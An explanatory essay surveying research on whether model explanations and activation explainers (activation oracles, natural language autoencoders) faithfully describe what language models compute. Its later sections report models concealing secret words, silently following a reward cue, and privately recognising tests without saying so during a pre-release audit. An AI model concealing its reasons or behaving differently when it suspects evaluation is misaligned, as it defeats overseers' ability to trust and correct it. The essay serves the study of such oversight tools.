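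The advantage could also come from a model's opinions about the subject. Perhaps whenever anyone asked about employees, GPT-5.2 would write that short tenure makes people leave, and its answers tend to follow that view. Its explanation would then predict its answers better than Sonnet's could, even if it contained nothing about how GPT-5.2 computed a given answer. One could test this by asking GPT-5.2, before it sees any profile, what makes employees leave, and giving the predictor that general statement instead of the explanation. If the statement worked as well, the advantage would not require any access to GPT-5.2's computation.

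Differences between predictors may also account for some of the swap's small effect. According to the paper's main text, the predictors came from outside both models' families, but the formula in its appendix excludes only the explainer's family. The two conditions may therefore have used different sets of predictors, and the predictors' accuracy with explanations ranged from 77% to 84%.

Explanations from models with no access to the target's computation kept 88% to 95% of the predictive gain, but the share depends on which models supply the explanations. When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 swapped explanations only with each other, the explanations kept between 72% and 90% of the gain, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used.

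Outside explainers might do better than this if asked to explain the target's answers. In the swap, each model explained its own answer. Nobody asked Sonnet why GPT-5.2 had answered yes or showed it how GPT-5.2 had answered about other employees. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' own explanations contain information that "is not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". This conclusion is too strong, because the experiment didn't test whether an explainer could derive that information. A decision tree fitted to GPT-5.2's answers about several hundred employees, like the one Zhang and colleagues fitted to their search-and-rescue agents, might well show how much tenure mattered.

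Using only explainers that gave the same answer as the target probably has the opposite effect and makes outside explanations look better. A model that agrees with the target about one employee is more likely to agree about a similar one, so its reasons are more likely to fit. The restriction is still reasonable, since reasons for "no" would be a strange explanation of a "yes". The experiment also dropped questions on which no outside model agreed with the target. A bank that uses one explainer for one loan model has to explain every refusal, including the odd ones that no other model would have made, which an applicant or inspector has most reason to question.

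### How explanations change predictions

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' bias toward predicting too many changes. When the target's answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. A predictor given two profiles side by side may treat their differences as important, while a list of five reasons, four of which still hold, suggests that the answer will stay the same.

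Any sensible list of reasons could have this effect, whoever wrote it, which may be why the swapped explanations did so well. If the targets' answers stayed the same in two-thirds of the pairs, the correction would account for the whole gain in accuracy for three of the five predictors.

Explanations also help stronger predictors less. The two strongest gained about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Even after normalisation, the gain falls from about a third for the weaker predictors to under a quarter for the stronger ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, where explanations improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The same explanation can therefore get quite different scores depending on the predictor.

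Sometimes all five predictors were wrong even though they had the target's own explanation. This happened for 5.8% of pairs with Gemini 3 Flash, 15.1% with Qwen 3 0.6B, and between 6% and 9% with most of the larger models. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The figures are an upper limit on how often an explanation misled all five predictors, because they include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

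One of the clearest examples is a dilemma about a car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier and explained that a car shouldn't actively redirect harm towards pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. Someone who believed either explanation would have predicted the barrier again. Swapping the two explanations wouldn't have changed that prediction, since both gave the same false principle. Across all the dilemmas, a model's own explanation had an advantage of only 0.9 points over another model's.

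In the income questions, highly misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant features, rather than hiding their use of sensitive ones. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white executive who had never married and a low one for the same executive when she was Black and divorced, but its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the example doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

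### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question on its own. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for this with text classifiers that assign, for example, an occupation to a short biography or an emotion to a comment. The predictors were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. They were given 20 texts with the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts.

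The explanations were either the words that mattered most to the label, concepts extracted from the classifier's activations, or reasons written by a separate language model. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the classifier only half the time.

Yet when the predictors received only the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, they agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, a predictor that matches all the correct labels must also make 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

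0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The language models presumably misread some of the same ambiguous texts as the classifier. Adding examples and explanations left most predictions unchanged, and the gains were small for three of the four predictors. Telling a predictor to imitate the classifier, even where their answers would differ, generally lowered its score.

Explanations of very different quality could also score the same. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "D.D.S." and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on average on the texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

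Hiding the class names stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it allows another form of label leakage. When the researchers replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", the concept explanation that scored best, above every real method, simply linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". This revealed which label was which but described nothing about how the classifier works.

Normalised simulatability gain partly avoids the first problem, because it subtracts how well a predictor does without the explanation. The questions in the swap experiment were also hard to answer from general knowledge. The target models' average accuracy was between 39% and 68% on the six datasets with known answers, so the right answer would often have been a poor guide to the target's answer.

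However, if a predictor makes little use of the explanations' content, good and bad explanations will get similar scores, as they did for the dentists. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for this. The 88% to 95% that swapped explanations kept may partly reflect this problem, so it doesn't show that they were 88% to 95% as faithful as the originals. The predictors did use something in the explanations, because accuracy rose by up to 11 points. Shuffling the explanations between cases, as Chen did with feature labels, would show how much of that rise depended on their content.

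Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that predictors ignore explanations. They tested only fairly small models without reasoning, on mostly familiar tasks. The explanations helped most on comments with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on harder tasks and on more cases where the target is wrong. They also recommend always including an explanation that only leaks the label, so that researchers can see whether a real method beats it.

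### Feature attributions in words

An outside explainer can also gather evidence by running the target model on altered inputs. Feature attribution methods such as LIME score how much each part of an input affected the output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth turned such scores into sentences and compared them with models' own explanations. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from their passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

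The attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured the effect on the target's answer. A fixed template then presented the most influential part after a phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, with instructions to add nothing. The table shows the percentage-point increase in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

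| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with a sentence and single words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Target's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with single words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

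The template with a whole sentence beat the target's after-the-fact explanation for all three models. So a crude outside explainer with evidence about the target can help a predictor more than the target's own fluent account. This is more encouraging for outside explanations than the result of the swap, where the explainers had no such evidence.

The gain doesn't prove that the sentence-level explanations are faithful, because a sentence that helps with one question may also help with the next. Altering that part of the passage affected the target's answer, which is stronger evidence. But only the attribution method provides this evidence, and a reader of the finished explanation has to trust that its wording matches what the method found.

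GPT-4o-mini's rewritten sentences were more fluent but helped less, raising accuracy by only about 2 points. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain for Llama was 0.6 points. The paper concludes that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. Someone who reads only the rewritten sentence could not tell how much useful evidence was missing.

The reasoning the target wrote before its answer did best, but much of its value wasn't specific to the target. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much, in predicting the other two models' answers.

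Some of the reasoning nearly answered the second question. In the paper's example, that question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and Llama's step-by-step reasoning already included the fact that the passage never mentions that office. Reasoning may have less of an advantage when the questions don't share a passage. On the general-knowledge questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations written after the answer did slightly better than reasoning.

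### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Many people now read one model's account of another's reasoning without choosing to. Claude models can reason in text before they answer, and Anthropic usually shows users a summary of that text instead of the original. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, a different model from the one the user called writes the summary. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason. It also states that the thinking model doesn't receive the summary, and that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full.

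The summarising model has much better evidence than the bank's explainer, because it works from the reasoning that the first model wrote. Its account can still go wrong, because the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and the summary may leave out part of the reasoning. Suppose a model writes 700 words about a loan application, mostly about income, and then one sentence saying that the applicant's postcode decides the outcome. A summary could cover the discussion of income accurately and omit that sentence. The applicant would again read that her income was too low, although this time the real reason was in the original text.

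Anthropic says that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of the thinking process, but gives no figure for how often it does. Users pay for the full reasoning, so they can tell that the summary is shorter by comparing the number of tokens on the bill with the number they see, but they can't tell what it omits.

Simulatability wouldn't measure the omissions either. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning was available, Mayne and colleagues found that predictors did better with the explanation in the model's reply than with the raw reasoning. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so a short text can help a predictor more even though it leaves out most of the reasoning. The target model wrote those explanations itself, so the comparison doesn't show how well a second model summarises.

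To measure what summaries omit, researchers would need both the full reasoning and its summary. They could change a feature of the input that the full reasoning cites, confirm that the answer changes, and count how often the summary had mentioned that feature. A provider could do this with its own records, but would have to repeat it over time, since Anthropic warns that its summarisation method may change. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that no thinking is returned by default, and that developers can request summaries.

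## Explainer models that read another model's activations

A model that summarises another model's written reasoning can't report what the writing leaves out. Some of the missing information may still be in the activations, but these are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in words. The bird generator also received activations, but it learned from people's descriptions of birds, whereas some newer explainers learn from measurements of the target model.

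### An activation in place of a word

A language model first turns each word of its prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Its layers then update these lists in sequence. An activation from another model is also a list of numbers, so a researcher can insert it into the explainer's prompt where an embedding would go. Li and colleagues used prompts like "What does … mean at layer 12?", with the activation in the gap. The explainer processes the activation along with the words and writes an answer.

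The inserted list has to be the right length. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers for each word, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B uses 8,192. To bridge the difference, Li and colleagues multiply the target's activation v by a grid of weights Π, called a projection:

u = Πv

The projection Π computes each of the 8,192 numbers in u as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in v. It has about 34 million weights, and each layer of the target needs its own projection. The weights can start at random and improve as the explainer trains. Alternatively, researchers can fit them beforehand, so that training starts with Πv close to the activation the explainer itself produces on the same text.

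### Which model describes Llama's features best?

Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Mayne and colleagues had looked for such an advantage by swapping explanations of answers, but Li and colleagues looked for it in explanations of a model's internals. They use "its own" loosely, because the explainer is a copy of the target model, and training changes the copy's weights while the target's stay fixed.

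Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B, for which a sparse autoencoder had found about 131,000 features per layer. Each explainer received a feature's direction and learned to write Neuronpedia's label for it. GPT-4.1-mini then judged how closely each explainer's descriptions of 1,550 unseen features matched Neuronpedia's labels. The researchers also calculated simulation scores, as Bills and colleagues had for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. They scored descriptions of full activations from web text the same way, although the explainers had trained only on features. The table gives all scores out of 100.

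| Explainer | Match with stored label | Simulation, features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
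| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five tries | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The copy of the target clearly beat Qwen3-8B and, on full activations, the much larger 70B model. On full activations, both of these outside explainers did worse than reusing the label of the most similar training feature. The copy also needed less data, reaching 71% of its final score for matching labels with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

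But an explainer's similarity to the target seems to matter more than whether it is a copy of the target. Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as the target and similar training but different weights, did as well as the copy. It should have done worse if only the target had privileged access to its features. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, an instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 for matching labels, while a copy of the target scored only 43.5.

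Li and colleagues similarly conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. By one of their measures, the similarity to the target was 97% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Qwen. But this measure compares the numbers at the same positions in the two models' activations, and separately trained networks need not store the same information in the same positions. Qwen may therefore represent much of what Llama does in a different arrangement. The fitted projection raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so some of that model's disadvantage came from arrangement. Qwen's projection started at random, so Qwen might also have done better with a fitted one.

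Another problem is that language models wrote the stored labels. A person examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible match score. Only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer, while about 44 scored low because the stored label was poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the stored label was about computational processes. Bad labels could also have raised scores, because an explainer that had learned to repeat a wrong label would have received the top score. The check could not find such cases because it covered only low scores.

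### Predicting what a change will do

For two other tasks, Li and colleagues determined the correct answers by running the target. In the intervention task, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from several countries. The researchers replaced its activations at one word with those from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. The explainer received the Paris prompt, the location of the swap and the replacement activations. It had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

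In the removal task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer received the question and the hint, but no activations, and predicted what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

| Target | Explainer | Intervention | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
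| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

These tasks are much better tests of faithfulness than matching stored labels, because an explainer can't score well just by writing what people would expect. The untrained models did badly, which suggests that the ability comes from training. For both targets, a copy of the target made the best predictions. But neither task included a close relative such as Llama-3-8B, so the results don't show whether the explainer needs the target's own weights or only similar ones.

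The copies' advantage in the intervention task seems to have come mostly from something other than reading the activation. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without the activation, Qwen's accuracy in explaining itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%. Each still explained itself better than the other model did with the activation. A copy of the target can work through the same prompt and arrive at the answers the target would give. In the removal task, it can answer the question as if the hint weren't there.

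That is an advantage, and its predictions are often right. But anyone who can run the target model could delete the hint and see what happens, without training an explainer. Li and colleagues think such explanations should supplement direct experiments, and that people should check them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Activation oracles and the hidden word

An activation oracle is an explainer trained to answer any question about any activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Activation Oracles*. They built on LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in 2024. Earlier explainers of this type were trained on narrow sets of questions.

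Karvonen and colleagues insert activations slightly later than Li and colleagues do. They put placeholder words in the oracle's prompt and, after its second layer, add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without anyone adjusting their strength by hand.

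The oracles trained on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict the words before or after it. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, for instance about whether a film review was positive or a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 or so asked about instructions the target had received at the start of a conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. This training rewards an oracle for reporting information in the activations, whether or not the target used that information to produce its output.

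Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether an oracle could find something that the text didn't mention. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They told each version to state its word, and it didn't. They then gave the oracle the activations from that exchange and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle, which had trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma model, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

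In a similar test, models followed an instruction given in code and kept it secret. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method. In another test, the oracle received the difference between the activations of an original model and a retrained version while both processed a request for a joke. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions could roughly identify the topic of the retraining, such as risky financial advice. An existing method did about equally well.

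The oracle named a hidden word in one case out of five, which is impressive because the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. It was wrong in the other four and gave no warning. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrongly and haven't learned to express uncertainty. They also point out that an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer.

### Could the explainer just be reading the input?

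Suppose the bank's loan model is a language model, and an oracle receives the activations the model produces while processing the woman's application. These activations probably contain most of the form, including her income. When someone asks why the model refused her, the oracle could reconstruct the form from the activations, reason as a loan officer would, and answer that her income was too low. The oracle would have used the activations only to recover the form, so its answer would not describe how the model made the decision.

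Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Belinda Li, who led the experiments on Llama's features, is a different researcher.) The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. It tests Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to explain activations, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model on LatentQA questions.

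The first test used questions that earlier studies had used to show that such methods work. One asks for a country's currency, based on activations from a text that mentions the country. For comparison, an ordinary model answered the same questions from the original text, without activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the text-only model and LIT both averaged 64% over six subjects, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that an explainer has found anything beyond the text.

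Millicent Li and colleagues next checked whether activations contain enough information to rebuild the text. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from one layer's activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64% on the six subjects. Rebuilding the text would therefore be enough to explain LIT's scores, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

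### Facts that only the target knows

A better test uses information that is neither in the text nor known to the explainer. For this, Millicent Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They trained the target on biographies of these people, then gave its activations to an explainer that hadn't seen the biographies and asked it about the people.

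In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, so an explainer could guess them from the name alone. LIT got the country right 72% of the time and averaged 33% accuracy across the six attributes. In another version, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, and LIT's average fell to about 4%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so LIT was mostly guessing from the name.

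LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on made-up countries, foods and sports. This version of the test may be too strict, because an explainer might detect something about a food but be unable to produce a name it has never encountered. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore trained the explainer on the made-up facts as well. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, and LIT's accuracy rose to an average of 24%.

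They then used this better-informed explainer on a target that had never learned the facts. A faithful explainer should have found nothing, but LIT still gave the "right" answer 27% of the time. An explainer can attribute its own knowledge to the target, and this is hard to notice when both models know roughly the same things.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA, with shuffled attributes for 100 people, to see whether activation oracles would do better. The target's prompt contained only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva." For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but broader training made no clear difference for that model.

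The oracles had never trained on these people, so their improvement is decent evidence that they read something from the target beyond its input. But 14% is low when the target itself answered over 80% of direct questions correctly. The oracles may have scored low because the activations don't contain the facts in an easily readable form, since a simple classifier that Millicent Li and colleagues trained to read such attributes from activations averaged only 25%. Someone who only wants the facts would do better to ask the target, but an oracle becomes useful when the target won't answer, as with the secret words.

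A correct answer on these tests shows only that the target model's activations contained a fact. The target may not have used that fact, as with the beak in the grebe classifier.

### Better questions for oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Users had complained that oracles invented details or gave answers too vague to check. The researchers suspected that the LatentQA training questions encouraged both problems, because these were often about prompt details that were hard to recover from activations, so the oracle had to guess.

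They replaced these questions with ones about the target's own reasoning. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a passage that the target had written while working on a problem. Claude split the passage in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations while it wrote that part. For example, the activations might show that the target was about to abandon its current approach. An oracle that only reconstructed the earlier text would do badly on such questions.

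The researchers also trained the oracle on more text written by the target, gave it activations from several neighbouring layers, and inserted them at greater strength. The average chance-adjusted score on their new benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, with the new questions contributing the largest single gain. These questions initially made invented details more common because the oracle was making more specific claims, but the later changes raised a score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and warn that the language models judging the answers are unreliable.

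One AObench test addresses the reconstruction problem directly by giving the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and checking whether its answers differ meaningfully. The improved oracle did considerably better on this test. But an oracle could also reconstruct the earlier context from the activations, so a changed answer doesn't prove that it found anything a reader of the whole passage would miss.

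Comparing an oracle with a model that has the whole text is more informative. In one test, an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score beat that of Qwen3-8B itself, which received the full text and the same question but had no special training for the task. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model in the same way as the oracle, and it performed about as well, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they think oracles would still be useful for auditing other models or checking what an activation contains, but would be no better than reading the text for monitoring.

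Repeating a question can help identify unreliable answers. On a hidden-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, they got an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. This filters out inconsistent guesses, but it wouldn't catch an error the oracle repeats. For example, an oracle that rebuilt the loan application every time could give the woman's income as the reason in all ten answers.

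### When the model being explained changes

Explainers that learn from measurements can also go out of date. Their training answers describe the target as it was when researchers ran it, and companies often train a model further afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model that explains itself keeps up with changes in its own behaviour. Its explainers predict how an answer would change if someone removed part of the input, as in the hint task, and they don't receive inserted activations.

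The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without hints and turned them into explanations such as "The response would change to B". They then trained the model to give these explanations while penalising it for changing its answers to the questions themselves:

loss = −log p(e | q) + λ KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term rewards the recorded explanation e in response to a question q about the hint's effect. KL measures how far the model's probabilities p for an answer y to the input x have moved from the original model's, p₀, and λ scales this penalty.

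Despite the penalty, some answers changed during training, so some of the recorded explanations became out of date. On new questions, the trained model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time and its own current behaviour about 88% of the time. When the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases. The effect also appeared when the model judged who was at fault in personal disputes (82%) and when it predicted whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal (63%). Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and it is surprising because the model never trained on explanations of its new behaviour.

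To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model to explain the changed model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, about ten points below the changed model's accuracy in explaining itself. The two models were very similar, but unlike in the feature task, similarity wasn't enough to remove the changed model's advantage.

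This may be because a model that predicts its own answer can reuse the computation that produces the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts and measuring the effects on the answer and the explanation. Across the swap locations, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, which didn't show introspective coupling.

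The same tendency could mislead people who use an outside explainer. For example, a bank that trained one model to explain another could get explanations that mostly describe the explainer's own behaviour. The fresh copy's explanations matched its own behaviour better than that of the model it was trained to explain. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, while the penalty kept Qwen's own answers close to the original. The two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's.

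Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the trained model explained the original model better than it explained itself. This is useful for training an explainer for a fixed target, but less helpful for a model that has to explain itself after further training. The training formula that Belinda Li and colleagues used does not include the penalty.

Introspective coupling also extended to behaviour the model learned from other data. Guo and colleagues taught a model to answer nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, although its training data included no explanations of those answers. A version without the nonsense training predicted those answers only at chance level.

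It is still unclear when coupling appears. Coupling usually appeared only when the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour in about 70% of cases or more, but an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against that account. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of change, and the question always named the part of the input to remove. If the bank trained its loan model in this way, an inspector who asked about income might correctly learn that removing it would change nothing, but she would learn about the postcode only if she asked about that too.

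## Explanations scored by whether they rebuild the activation

An inspector who doesn't suspect the postcode won't ask about it, so she needs an explainer that can describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They had no correct descriptions of activations to train it on, so they scored each explanation by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from the text alone.

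### From an activation to text and back

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a list of feature strengths. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, rebuilds it from a few short paragraphs of English. One part, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes the explanation. The other part, the reconstructor, reads the explanation and estimates the activation. Training minimises

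L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, rescaled to length 1, z is the explanation, R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate and E is the average over activations and explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has to choose words, as the bird generator did, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

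FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Both parts start as copies of the target model, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense without further preparation. In some early runs, the text became garbled as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would use to predict the next words. It was told to focus on what that model must be "thinking about", but it never inspected the model, so it was guessing. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it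 had learned from Opus.

An NLA therefore gets its vocabulary from plausible guesses about a model's thinking, much as the bank's explainer got its own from loan officers. Unlike the bank's explainer, the NLA is rewarded in later training for using words that carry information about a real activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

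### A copy that becomes an outside explainer

Training changes the verbalizer's weights, which makes it a separate explainer from the target, like the copies of Llama that Belinda Li and colleagues trained. It receives one activation from one layer, without the original text, so it has no access to what the target's later layers do with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this separation may be an advantage. A deceptive model might lie when asked about its beliefs, but the verbalizer might still report those beliefs because its reward depends on conveying the activation.

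The shared origin is also a problem because a verbalizer built from the same base model as its target has the same background knowledge, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The verbalizer could therefore attribute its own knowledge to the target, as LIT did with the invented people in PersonaQA.

### Editing an explanation to change the output

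Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results and added it to the target's activation:

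h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

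These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activations that the target responds to appropriately. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was true. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the change in activations carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers incur a penalty. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" would probably produce a similar change even if the original explanation had been wrong about the activation.

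### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the only plausible cue for Russian in the prompt was the word "vodka". The explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

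The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. This discovery is the paper's best evidence that NLAs are useful, because the faulty data existed independently of the explanations. It supports the explanations' general theme but not each sentence in them.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed the tool's result.

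The best-known finding concerns a model recognising tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. These percentages aren't estimates of how often the model believed it was being tested, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 explanations suggested awareness. They sampled because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which is too many to explain every token in a long transcript.

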